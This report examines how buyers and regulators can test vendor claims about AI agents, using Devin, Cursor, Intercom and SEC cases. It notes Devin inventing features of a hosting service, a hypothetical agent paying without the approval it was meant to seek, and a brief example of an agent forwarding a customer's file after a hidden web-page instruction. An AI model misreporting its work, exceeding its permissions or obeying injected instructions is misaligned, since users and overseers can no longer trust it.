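# Verifying vendor claims about the autonomy, reliability and safety of AI agents

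## What vendors claim about AI agents and what the claims would have to mean

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a browser, a code editor or a company database. Companies sell agents for customer service, programming, sales and planning, and their advertising tends to make the same four claims: the agent works without people, it completes most of the tasks it is given, it improves itself, and it is safe. Buyers, regulators and researchers can check these claims in many ways, from reading a vendor's records to running their own trials. These checks only work on claims specific enough to be shown false, and much of the marketing is too vague to test.

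Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes text as input and produces text. On its own, the model can explain how to refund an order but cannot issue the refund. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies that deploy agents, divides the software around the model into a harness, which turns the model's outputs into actions and feeds the results back to it, and a scaffold, which adds tools, memory and planning aids. In common use, "scaffold" covers both. This software lets the agent work in a loop, in which it acts, observes what happened and acts again. The framework counts a system as an agent only if it has this loop. For example, an agent handling a refund might look up the order, find no match, search by email address instead, read the refund policy, issue the payment and confirm that it went through.

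According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), an agent's language model selects which actions to take, how many, and in what order while the task is under way. Two runs of the same agent on the same task can therefore take different paths, and a bad result early in a run becomes part of the model's input for later steps.

Vendors have no agreed definition of "agent" to meet. Lassiter and Bent found in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) that the field has used the term in disparate ways since the 1970s, and leading companies still define it differently. OpenAI's definition requires a system to accomplish tasks independently for the user, while Anthropic's requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. A system that plans its own work but stops to ask the user at every turn would arguably meet Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's.

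### Four claims that marketing runs together

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent does a job without a person deciding, correcting or doing part of it. The natural measure is the human intervention rate, the share of jobs in which a person had to step in, whether or not the customer saw it. Lassiter and Bent give it as $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$, where $N$ is the number of jobs and $h_i$ is 1 if somebody intervened in job $i$ and 0 otherwise. They also give a rate per step, total interventions over total steps, which distinguishes one correction in a run of two hundred steps from one in a run of five steps. A log that shows staff approving, repairing or finishing jobs that the vendor counted as autonomous would disprove the vendor's claim.

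Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent performs across repeated runs and changed conditions. It differs from the task-completion rate, which is the share of attempted tasks that end in a result meeting a stated standard. Two agents can each complete 90% of their tasks and differ in reliability. One may succeed every time on nine kinds of task and always fail on the tenth, so the buyer can avoid giving it that kind. The other may fail unpredictably on one in ten tasks of every kind, so somebody has to check all of its work. A claim of reliability does not hold if the agent completes a task one day and fails the identical task the next, or if a harmless change of wording makes it fail. A later section covers how researchers measure this.

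A vendor that calls its agent self-improving is claiming that the agent's own activity improves its performance. Most software gets better over time because its developers work on it, so a rising score is weak evidence that the agent improved itself. A buyer can test the claim by keeping the model, instructions and tools the same and giving the agent the same set of tasks before and after the period in which it supposedly learned. If the score does not rise, or rises only when the developers ship an update, the claim is false. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, advertises a "resolution learning loop". The research firm Forrester judged in *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* that Zendesk had yet to prove how autonomous the loop is.

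Safety is the hardest of the four to pin down, because "safe" doesn't specify which harms or under what conditions. Lassiter and Bent list using tools unsafely, leaking private data and overriding instructions among the ways an agent can do damage. They report a scoring method in which compliance is the share of tasks where the agent broke none of the stated rules, severity is how bad the breaches were, and risk is the probability of a breach multiplied by its expected severity. No number of clean runs can prove that an agent never does harm, though one leaked customer file would disprove it. After 300 clean runs, the breach rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A safety claim can therefore be checked only if it specifies the harms, the conditions and a maximum rate.

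None of the four implies another. An agent that deletes the wrong records every night, unaided, is autonomous and perfectly consistent.

### A scale of autonomy

Graded scales of automation are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely and to the levels of driving automation that carmakers and regulators now use. For agents, it adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which are defined by the role left to the user. Their paper illustrates all five levels with the same request, in which a user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

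- Level 1, the user as operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report on request and completes lines of code, and it acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion.
- Level 2, the user as collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the work: the agent reads the reports while the user analyses the data. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
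- Level 3, the user as consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, and asks the user which literature to pursue and whether the references look sound. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no means of taking over directly.
- Level 4, the user as approver. The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it or an action needs a signature, such as a login screen or the final format of the report.
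- Level 5, the user as observer. The agent delivers the finished report. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

On this scale, autonomy is a design choice, separate from ability. A very capable agent rates low if its developers make it ask before each action, while a weak one can rate high if its job is simple enough. Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's browser-using product Operator at level 2. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to act. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching.

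A level number means little unless the vendor names the scale. Lassiter and Bent compare several scales. One grades a system by how many of its tasks it does without oversight, another by the role the AI plays, and the OECD's by whether a person must approve an action or can only stop it. Feng and colleagues use "consultant" for level 3, where the human is the consultant, while another scheme uses it for level 2, where the AI is the consultant.

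To check a claimed level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The tester sets a pass mark and runs the agent alone on a set of tasks. If it passes, it is at level 5. If not, a standby user offers approvals, then advice, then a share of the work, round by round, until the agent passes. The log of that help determines the level. The proposal is sensible, but the help an agent needs depends on how hard the tasks are, so the result holds only for those tasks, even though the scale is meant to describe the agent's design. The scale also measures only the user's involvement. If the vendor's staff quietly finish the work, the agent looks like level 5 to the customer, so the human intervention rate has to count help from everyone.

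A vendor's stated level of autonomy can also be too low. If a bank buys an agent that is supposed to ask before each payment, and the agent pays without asking, the seller has understated its autonomy. The bank would probably mind this more than if the seller had overstated it. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent operates.

### AI washing and agent washing

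AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims about a product's use of AI or what its AI can do. Later sections describe cases that regulators have brought over it. Agent washing is the narrower practice of selling a chatbot, a script or ordinary automation as an AI agent. The trade publication ITPro treated it as a successor to AI washing. Agent washing can be recognized by the absence of a loop. A product that follows the same fixed steps whatever happens is a script, even if it produces fluent text.

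The best-known estimate of how common this is comes from a June 2025 press release by the research and advisory firm Gartner. Gartner (2025) described vendors rebranding assistants, chatbots and robotic process automation (software that repeats a fixed routine of clicks and entries) as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of agentic AI vendors were real. The method is not public. The release gives no criteria for a real vendor, no list of the 130 and no count of the companies Gartner examined. It refers clients to a separate report, to which The Stack traced the figure. The share of real vendors is also unknown, because "thousands" could mean 2,000, which would make it 6.5%, or 5,000, which would make it 2.6%. ITPro reported the figure as 130 products rather than 130 vendors. The estimate is best read as Gartner's opinion, in mid-2025, that most of what sellers then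 called agents did not deserve the name. That opinion may well have been right, but nobody outside Gartner can check it, and a buyer cannot use it to tell whether a particular product is genuine.

A later warning from Gartner (2026) is more useful because it includes criteria. Gartner wrote that truly autonomous supply chain planning software would have to generate plans, select the best one and execute it without human intervention. It found that most products did not yet meet this standard. A buyer can ask a vendor to demonstrate each step.

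### One headline figure taken apart

Many claims consist of a single percentage. In an invented example, a vendor says that its agent "resolves 90% of tickets autonomously". The buyer's help desk received 10,000 tickets in the period. The software sent 4,000 of them to the agent and the rest straight to staff. The agent closed 3,600, but 900 of those closed only because the person who filed the ticket stopped replying. That leaves 2,700 verified resolutions.

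| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Closed tickets as a share of those the agent received (3,600 of 4,000) | 90% |
| Closed tickets as a share of all tickets (3,600 of 10,000) | 36% |
| Verified resolutions as a share of tickets received (2,700 of 4,000) | 67.5% |
| Verified resolutions as a share of all tickets (2,700 of 10,000) | 27% |

The arithmetic is correct in every row. A manager deciding how many staff to keep needs a figure close to the one in the last row, and the figure in the first would badly mislead them. But 67.5% may understate the agent's success, because some of the 900 silent customers surely got what they wanted. If half of them did, the true figure is 3,150 of 4,000, or about 79%. Calling a random sample of the 900 would show roughly how many did.

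Vendors differ first in which cases they count. Intercom, which has since renamed itself Fin after its customer-service agent, changed its formula for the agent's resolution rate in the summer of 2026. It illustrated the change with a business that had 1,000 conversations. The agent was active in 750, had a chance to answer in 500 and resolved 250. The old formula divided 250 by 750, giving 33%, and the new one divides 250 by 500, giving 50%. The agent resolved 25% of all conversations under either formula. The company announced the change openly and still reports the share of all conversations resolved, and there is a fair argument for judging an agent only where it had a chance to answer. But the headline rate is the one people repeat. When Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of Fin in September, it advertised an average resolution rate of 76% without saying what it was a percentage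 of.

Vendors also differ in how they judge success when a customer stops replying, so the same silence can count as a success for one vendor and a failure for another. Intercom's billing rules count an "assumed resolution" when a customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help, even if the customer is frustrated, unless the agent detects the frustration and hands over to a person. The charge lapses if the customer comes back to the same conversation for help. The company's glossary entry, *Autonomous Resolution*, is stricter and has the agent confirm the outcome with the customer. An earlier Zendesk rule counted some conversations as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI check found the reply relevant, though a relevant reply may not solve the problem. Microsoft treats a session that goes quiet for an hour without resolution or escalation as abandoned, and calls the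 rate of such sessions a "fail-quietly signal".

Zendesk has since separated "verified" resolutions, where further signals confirm a satisfactory outcome, from "contained" ones, where no human got involved. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) told customers that from 18 May the automated resolution rate, which had counted only verified resolutions, would count both kinds and might therefore rise. Zendesk still bills only for verified resolutions. If the 900 silent closures in the invented example counted as contained, that agent's rate would rise from 67.5% to 90% overnight without any change to the product, and someone comparing reports from before and after could conclude that the agent had improved itself.

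Work that staff do out of the customer's sight is harder to infer from a percentage. Intercom can count a conversation as resolved even if a staff member joins it or closes it manually, as long as the agent had answered and the customer had not asked for more help. Salesforce's *AI Customer Service Automation in Australia*, a guide for buyers, warns that "X% handled by AI" can include cases that the agent tried to handle and then passed to a person. In the invented example, suppose that staff had corrected the agent's answers in 300 of the 2,700 verified tickets before sending them, without customers noticing. The autonomous share of the tickets received would drop to 60%.

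Finally, a figure applies only to one version of an agent, in one setting, at one time. Feng and colleagues propose that a certificate of autonomy lapse whenever the model, the tools or the environment changes, and completion rates call for the same caution. Salesforce's figures for Agentforce, its own agent, which it runs on its help site, have varied widely. In July 2025, as ITWeb reported, the company said that the agent resolved 85% of queries and escalated 5% of cases, which leaves 10% unexplained. Tableau, a Salesforce subsidiary, gave both "more than 85%" and "nearly 80%" in a single passage, at about a million requests. Salesforce put the figure at 63% at 2.6 million conversations and at 70% in June 2026, at 4.3 million inquiries (Salesforce, 2026). Past five million, its case-study page gave "more than 63%".

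The agent did not necessarily get worse. Over the same period it took on more languages and a telephone line, and the mix of questions may have shifted. After a year of operation, Salesforce also began to track separately the customers who ask for a human straight away. Any of these changes could move the rate by several points, and an outsider cannot tell from the published percentages alone which of them did.

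## Vendors' own reports and demonstrations

Most of what a buyer can read about an agent comes from the company selling it. Vendors publish system cards, benchmark scores, customer metrics, case studies and recorded demonstrations. A buyer can misunderstand the product even when every statement in these materials is true.

A system card is a developer's published report on the tests, limits and risks of a model or agent. Many vendors build their agents on another company's model, and that model's card usually doesn't cover the tools, memory and permissions the vendor adds. A model that reliably refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still forward a customer's file if it has access to email and reads a web page with a hidden instruction to do so.

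Vendors choose which benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) to report and which rivals to include in the chart. Customer metrics leave them even more room for choice. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* reports that Mercedes-Benz used Devin, Cognition's programming agent, to cut an eight-month modernization project to eight days, and that the bank Itaú automatically fixes 70% of its security vulnerabilities with it. The eight months is presumably an estimate, since companies rarely do the same project twice. The 70% figure would be more informative if Cognition gave the severity of the vulnerabilities and said whether staff review the fixes. Anthropic's case study of Cognition, one of its customers, highlights a 3.5-fold rise in merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per week after a switch to Claude Sonnet 3.6. At a fast-growing company, that number would probably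 rise whichever model it used.

Vendors also pick their case studies from their happiest customers. Demonstration videos are similarly selective, because the vendor picks the task, can record several attempts and can cut out the waiting. Even an unstaged, uncut recording shows only that the agent did the task once.

### The AI Agent Index

The most systematic count of what developers disclose is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* by Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026). They started with 95 candidate agents and kept 30. An agent had to work with limited oversight (at least level 2 on the five-level scale of autonomy), pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things in its environment and handle vague instructions. It also needed at least 10,000 searches, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer belonging to one of several industry transparency or safety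 initiatives. It had to be public, general-purpose and usable without programming skill. The index covers 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms as they stood on 31 December 2025.

For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields covering the product, the company behind it, and the agent's technical design, autonomy and controls, interactions with other systems, and safety and evaluation. They used public information and ran no tests of their own. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the companies had four weeks to send corrections. Only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

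| What the developer disclosed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Internal safety results | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by a third party | 3 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage of the paper gives the number as two, but the findings list all four.) Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields were empty. Business platforms had the highest share of empty entries, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat applications. Claude Code was the only agent with an entry in all eight fields, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had one each.

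Business vendors tend to offer security certificates, which cover how a company protects data. These are worth having, but they don't show whether an agent acts correctly. An agent on a secure server can still refund the wrong customer. HubSpot disclosed that an outside firm had tried to break into its Breeze agents, but did not give the method or the results.

An empty field means that the researchers found nothing public. The university's press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, described developers as "withholding evidence" of their safety practices, but the Index can't establish that. Some developers may have tested thoroughly and kept the results private, and others may have no evidence to withhold. Disclosure also doesn't make an agent safe, since a long system card can contain bad results. The contrast between what developers disclose about capability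 and about safety is smaller than it sounds. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found in the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, that developers describe their products' features at length, but 21 of the 30 agents in the new edition had no published capability benchmark, and for most of the 30, buyers had no published test results on either capability or safety.

### Devin's freelance job

Cognition introduced Devin in March 2024 with the announcement *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). The company wrote that it had tried "giving Devin real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelancers, "and it could do those too!" A video showed Devin writing and debugging code to run a computer-vision model and then compiling a report.

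The host of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs compared the video with the job posting. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client had asked for detailed instructions for running the model on a rented Amazon server. Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the posting, which left out this request, and told it to "figure it out". The error Devin found and fixed was in a file it had created itself. Devin took many hours, while the host did what the client had asked for in about 30 minutes. 80 Level noted that Devin did complete a task, but not the one in the posting.

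The announcement also gave a score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source software. Devin resolved 13.86% of them. The previous best was 1.96%, or 4.80% for models that were given the names of the files to edit. The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI-powered software developer Devin for better programming* pointed out that the comparison left out newer models such as Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Cognition disclosed that it had used a random quarter of the benchmark. That is about 570 problems, enough to put the margin of error at roughly three percentage points, so luck cannot explain the lead.

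Answer.AI, a research lab, later spent a month giving Devin tasks from the lab's own work. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (Husain, Flath and Whitaker, 2025) lists all 20 tasks with their outcomes: 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results. Devin moved data from a Notion database to a Google spreadsheet with a few minutes of human help. It also spent more than a day trying to deploy several applications in a way that the hosting service did not support, and made up features of the service. In another case, a team member worked on Devin's code for several hours, gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. Being unable to predict which tasks would succeed bothered the team more than the failures did.

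With only 20 tasks, a success rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 36%. The testers also graded the results themselves, without a standard set in advance. Six of the 14 failures involved FastHTML or nbdev, programming tools central to Answer.AI's own work, so a company with more ordinary software might have seen better results. But many companies have unusual internal tools, and these tasks may be the most informative ones for them.

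Cognition's best defence is its own announcement, which described Devin as completing tasks "for you to review" and gave a benchmark score of about 14%. Devin's 15% success rate in Answer.AI's trial was close to that score, although the tasks were different and Cognition had been updating Devin for months. The videos created higher expectations, but the trial would not have surprised anyone who had taken the benchmark seriously.

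An engineer at the AI company Liquid AI got a similar result in *Testing Devin* (2024), with one full and one partial success in ten tasks, for $212. But the company kept its subscription. Four months later, in *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer recommended expecting Devin to do 30–50% of the work on a task. An agent that rarely finishes a job can still save a good deal of labour, which a completion rate doesn't measure.

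These trials are now old, and the one at Answer.AI is not a good guide to how Devin performs today. Amplifying, which tracks coding agents' public activity, counted 83,590 pull requests from Devin on the code-hosting site GitHub between 24 August and 18 October 2026. Developers merged 70.4% of them. This isn't a completion rate either, because people choose what to give Devin and may correct its work before accepting it.

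### Cursor's web browser

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI agents. On 14 January 2026 it published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, in which its engineer Wilson Lin described running hundreds of agents on a single project. Their goal was "building a web browser from scratch". They ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Lin linked to the code and showed the browser on screen, but did not say how to run it or how well it worked.

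Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the browser "kind of works" and that the agents had run for a week without human intervention. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the post drew over 6 million views. As the story spread, a headline in The Decoder, *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems*, left out the "kind of" and ended with "and delivers a working browser". But a Cursor engineer told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today".

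Two days after the announcement, a programmer who goes by embedding-shapes tried to compile the code into a runnable program, but it failed with 34 errors. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), embedding-shapes reported checking the last 100 saved versions and finding none that compiled cleanly. The programmer conceded that Cursor had never said the browser worked, and proposed that, at a minimum, a claimed browser should compile and display a simple web page.

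Cursor then fixed the build and added instructions. The programmer Simon Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window. In a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reported that Google's home page and his own site were legible and mostly correct, with some obvious glitches. So the critic was right about the code Cursor had published, but the project was closer to working than one might guess from the 34 errors.

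Lin gave Cursor's explanation in *Towards self-driving codebases*. When the system required every change to be free of errors, a single typo could stop all the agents, so Cursor let them submit changes with small errors for other agents to fix later. Lin described the output as "almost entirely runnable" and suggested that such a system needs a final clean-up before release. This is a reasonable way to run the experiment, but Cursor could have avoided most of the criticism by doing the clean-up before announcing the result.

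The other two parts of the claim also need qualifying. The agents did not work entirely "from scratch", because they used existing software for some components, including a library that handles part of page layout. Lin called this an oversight in the instructions and reported that a later run with explicit rules corrected it. Some readers wrongly suspected that the agents had merely wrapped an existing browser engine. Willison thought the glitches ruled this out.

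On the claim of work "without human intervention", Lin told Willison in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026) that people could stop a run once it had started but could not steer it. Between runs, Cursor's staff rewrote the instructions as they saw what was going wrong. The human intervention rate was therefore zero for a single run of about a week, but not for the whole project. A buyer told that an agent worked alone for a week should ask how many earlier attempts it took to get the instructions right.

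embedding-shapes then built a browser too, by directing a single coding agent for three days. It came to 20,000 lines, against roughly 1.6 million for Cursor's, and it displayed web pages without using any outside Rust libraries, as Willison (2026) reported in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a person guided that agent throughout and Cursor was mainly studying how large groups of agents coordinate. It does show that a million lines of code is a poor measure of achievement.

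### When the vendor charges per resolution

In customer service, a vendor's self-reported success can also determine the bill. According to *Fin pricing*, Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin. The charge applies both to "confirmed" resolutions, where the customer replies with something like "that helped", and to assumed ones, where the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of Fin's last answer. At that price, the 900 silent closures in the invented ticket example would add $891 to the bill.

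Other vendors have similar arrangements. My AskAI's *What is Outcome-Based Pricing?* (2026) gives Zendesk's price as $1.50 per resolution, and Sacra's *Decagon per-resolution outcome pricing* puts Sierra's at about the same. Decagon charges nothing when its agent passes a case to a person.

A good argument for outcome-based pricing is that the vendor bears part of the cost of a weak agent. Des Traynor, Intercom's co-founder, said in Bloomberg Intelligence's *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026) that the company charges only "when we did the work properly". By contrast, a vendor that charges for each employee who uses its software loses money when an agent makes some of those employees unnecessary, and a vendor that charges per conversation earns the same whether or not the agent helps.

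However, the vendor also writes the definition, designs the agent and does the counting. My AskAI, which competes with Intercom and promotes pricing by usage, makes this objection, and it is a fair one. Under Intercom's rules, if the customer goes silent, Intercom can charge if Fin had given an answer but not if it had asked a clarifying question. A vague answer can therefore earn money when a sensible question would not. Making it harder to reach a person could also raise revenue. Buyers should know about these incentives, although none of this is evidence that Intercom acts on them, and a vendor that did so would risk losing customers.

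Intercom has also expanded what it bills for. It now charges for "outcomes", which include some cases that Fin hands to a person. Sher explains in *Fin AI Agent outcomes* that if a business sets up a procedure that ends in a handoff to its staff, and Fin follows it to that point, the handoff also costs $0.99. Identifying a promising sales lead costs $9.99, even if Fin then only directs the person to sign up on their own. These services may well be useful, but the number of billed outcomes is no longer the number of problems Fin solved, and Intercom calculates its resolution rate separately.

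Intercom cancels the charge when a customer comes back, but buyers have some protection beyond that. Sher describes how a business can look up every conversation that produced a charge, so a buyer could pick 200 assumed resolutions at random and ask the customers whether they got what they needed. If they replied, the survey could catch customers who gave up on the chat and telephoned instead, whom the cancellation rule would miss.

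### Self-reports as claims to test

A vendor's report is most useful when its claims are specific enough for others to test. Cursor published its code, so a stranger could find the fault within two days and Willison could confirm the repair three days later. In the same announcement, Cursor reported that an agent had made video rendering in a forthcoming product 25 times faster. That may be true, but outsiders could not check it because Cursor released neither the code nor the measurements. The host of Internet of Bugs could check the Upwork video because he could find the original job posting and do the work himself.

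Before relying on a vendor's figure, a buyer can ask for the agent's version, the full task list, the number of attempts, the instructions and an account of all human help, including help between runs. A vendor with a sound result should be able to supply most of this, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary. A vendor's admissions deserve more weight than its favorable claims. Cognition had little reason to understate Devin's SWE-bench score, so its figures were good evidence that Devin would fail at most such tasks.

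## Enforcement over claims made to investors

A buyer usually has to trust what a vendor says about how much human help its agent gets, but US investigators can check. If a company appears to have lied about its product while selling shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets, can subpoena its internal messages, records and contracts, and question its employees under oath. Federal prosecutors have similar powers. Cases brought by the SEC and prosecutors contain some of the best public evidence of how automated particular products were, though there are few such cases and the most detailed one has not yet reached a verdict.

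### What counts as securities fraud

Broadly, securities fraud is making a false or misleading statement about something material, with a culpable state of mind, in connection with the sale of shares or other securities. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, as the consultancy StoneTurn explains. Whether an app needs hundreds of workers to function would easily be material. A literally true statement can also be fraudulent if it omits a fact the listener needs to avoid being misled.

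The required state of mind depends on the charge. Under Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule, the SEC must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Parts of Section 17(a), another antifraud provision, also cover negligence. Internal records matter because they can show both what the product did and what the company's executives knew at the time.

This enforcement doesn't depend on any law about AI. *The First Real Test*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, groups the AI cases with those of Theranos, which ran most of its blood tests on other companies' machines, and Nikola, whose promotional video showed a truck rolling downhill rather than driving under its own power.

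### Nate

Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to automate checkout at online shops. When a user tapped "buy" on a pair of sneakers in the Nate app, the app was supposed to choose the size, enter the address and payment details, and confirm the order. Today a company would probably market this as an AI agent. The fullest accounts of the case are the SEC's *Complaint* (2025) and *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a summary of the criminal indictment by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. Both consist of allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty.

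Nate's pitch to its first large investors described the product as "a digital assistant able to transact online without human intervention". While checking the company, one investor asked Saniger about its "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". The investor was right to ask for this figure, which is very nearly the human intervention rate. On 28 February 2020, Saniger replied that success ranged "from 93% to 97%", and was above 99% for Nate's target customers and the sites they used most.

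The reply covered "the automation piece only", excluded problems such as declined cards and sold-out items, and assumed a user base that "fairly represents the entire world". The investor had asked how often people stepped in, and according to the SEC, people were completing virtually every order by hand. A defense lawyer could still argue that the reply was a hedged estimate of how well one component worked. The investor put in $4 million five weeks after the reply.

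The U.S. Attorney's Office puts the true automation rate at "effectively zero percent". Nate had acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but the AI could never complete purchases consistently. Hundreds of contractors, known as "purchasing assistants", placed the orders instead from a call center in the Philippines. The SEC cites a message of 11 June 2021 in which an employee confirmed to Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate closed a second funding round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares.

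Much of the case concerns concealment, which bears on what Saniger knew. Nate had an internal dashboard showing the automation rate. Prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and sometimes explained this by calling the data a "trade secret". White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* reports that the indictment also accuses him of having the contractors remove any mention of Nate from their social media profiles.

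Investors who tried the app saw it work. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations to make sure test purchases went through, and gave staff a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could complete the investors' later orders promptly. When a tropical storm hit the Philippines in October 2021, Nate opened a second call center in Romania to deal with the backlog. CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI allegedly defrauded* reports the allegation that he had investors' orders put first during this period, so the investors probably never noticed the delay.

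A vendor that recognizes its testers can defeat even an unannounced test. An investor could have run a better test by placing an order from an account that Nate had no reason to connect with an investor, and timing it. Saniger had told another firm that orders took 10 seconds on average, and the SEC says that manual processing took substantially longer. A slow order would have been a good reason to ask for the records, though it would not have proved that a person was typing.

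In the fall of 2021, Nate began to complete a significant share of purchases with bots, simple programs that each work only on particular websites. These orders went through without a person, so the claim of automation became partly true, but the claim of intelligence did not. Saniger had dismissed bots in his own pitch because they "crash every time the merchant adds a new product to the site". An intervention rate alone would not have revealed this problem, since a bot and a capable agent could have the same rate until the shops changed their pages.

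In June 2022 the technology publication The Information cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. According to Quinn Emanuel, Saniger then told investors that people were only "in the loop" for payment risk, labeling data, training and "edge cases". Many honest AI companies use people in these ways, so the explanation was hard for an outsider to reject. Nate failed to raise more money and dissolved in January 2023. Its investors had put in more than $42 million and lost nearly all of it.

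Prosecutors and the SEC brought charges on 9 April 2025. The criminal case has one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI* (2025) reported Saniger's not guilty plea in December 2025 and a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. The court then set a September 2026 deadline for pretrial motions and a status conference for 5 November. No public account of that conference seems to have appeared by early December, and there is no report of a verdict or a plea deal. The SEC's civil case has moved more slowly, partly because the agency had to serve the papers in Spain.

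### Presto Automation

Presto sold restaurants Presto Voice, a system that took drive-through orders. Presto settled with the SEC, so the SEC's order, *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), contains findings, although Presto neither admitted nor denied them.

The SEC found that Presto had misled investors about who owned the technology. From November 2021 to September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on speech recognition from another company, Hi Auto. In its filings, Presto called it "our technology". One press release mentioned a partnership with Hi Auto, but the SEC judged that this did not adequately disclose how much Presto relied on that company.

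Presto began installing its own version in September 2022. The software turned the customer's speech into text and displayed it to workers in places such as the Philippines and India, who entered every order. The software then read a confirmation back to the customer. Between October 2022 and May 2023, Presto told investors in five registration statements that the product eliminated human order taking. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, still needed workers to enter about 70% of orders.

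Presto also reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but these counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff. If staff stepped in on 5 orders out of 100, the rate was 95% even if remote workers entered all 100. The figure was useful to restaurant managers who wanted to know how often employees would have to take over. But it was badly misleading about whether Presto would have to hire more people as it added restaurants, which investors needed to know.

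Presto executives had questioned the company's claims in internal messages. In October 2022 one advised against using "automation rate" with customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023 another objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95% when the "AI is doing NONE of the work". That was a slight exaggeration, because the software did transcribe the speech. Outsiders would probably never have seen these messages without the SEC's investigation.

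For the units that ran on Hi Auto's technology, the SEC objected that Presto presented the reported rates without disclosing that they were Hi Auto's results, based on data that Hi Auto had supplied and Presto had not verified. The SEC did not find that the rates were false. It also found that Presto did not understand Hi Auto's system well enough to claim that the system eliminated human order taking. Agent vendors that repeat a model developer's figures could face the same objection.

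Presto paid no penalty, and the SEC charged it only under provisions that do not require intent. White & Case says the conduct was similar to what prosecutors allege against Saniger, and attributes his harsher treatment to the Justice Department's growing confidence with AI cases. However, the firm represented Presto, and the cases differ. The SEC's account of Presto describes careless or evasive wording and executives who argued about it, while the allegations against Saniger include a hidden dashboard, a list of investors to deceive and a false "trade secret" story.

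### Delphia and Global Predictions

In March 2024 the SEC settled its first AI-washing cases, which were against two investment advisers and did not involve agents. As Quinn Emanuel recounts, Delphia had advertised that its machine learning could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these claims false and misleading. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. The cases concerned whether the firms had the AI they advertised, which is easier to establish than how well an AI works without people.

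### Lawsuits by shareholders

Shareholders can also sue, usually in a class action after a company's share price has dropped. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts the AI-related suits in US federal courts.

| Year | AI-related securities class actions |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 |
| 2021 | 8 |
| 2022 | 6 |
| 2023 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 |
| 2025 | 16 |
| 2026, first half | 15 |

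The rise in suits is a poor measure of how common false claims about AI products are. Of the 15 suits in the first half of 2026, six concerned only data centers, infrastructure or hardware. The other nine concerned companies that develop or use AI, but did not necessarily involve claims about what a product can do. More companies also talk to investors about AI than in 2020, so the number of suits could have grown even if the share of false claims had stayed the same.

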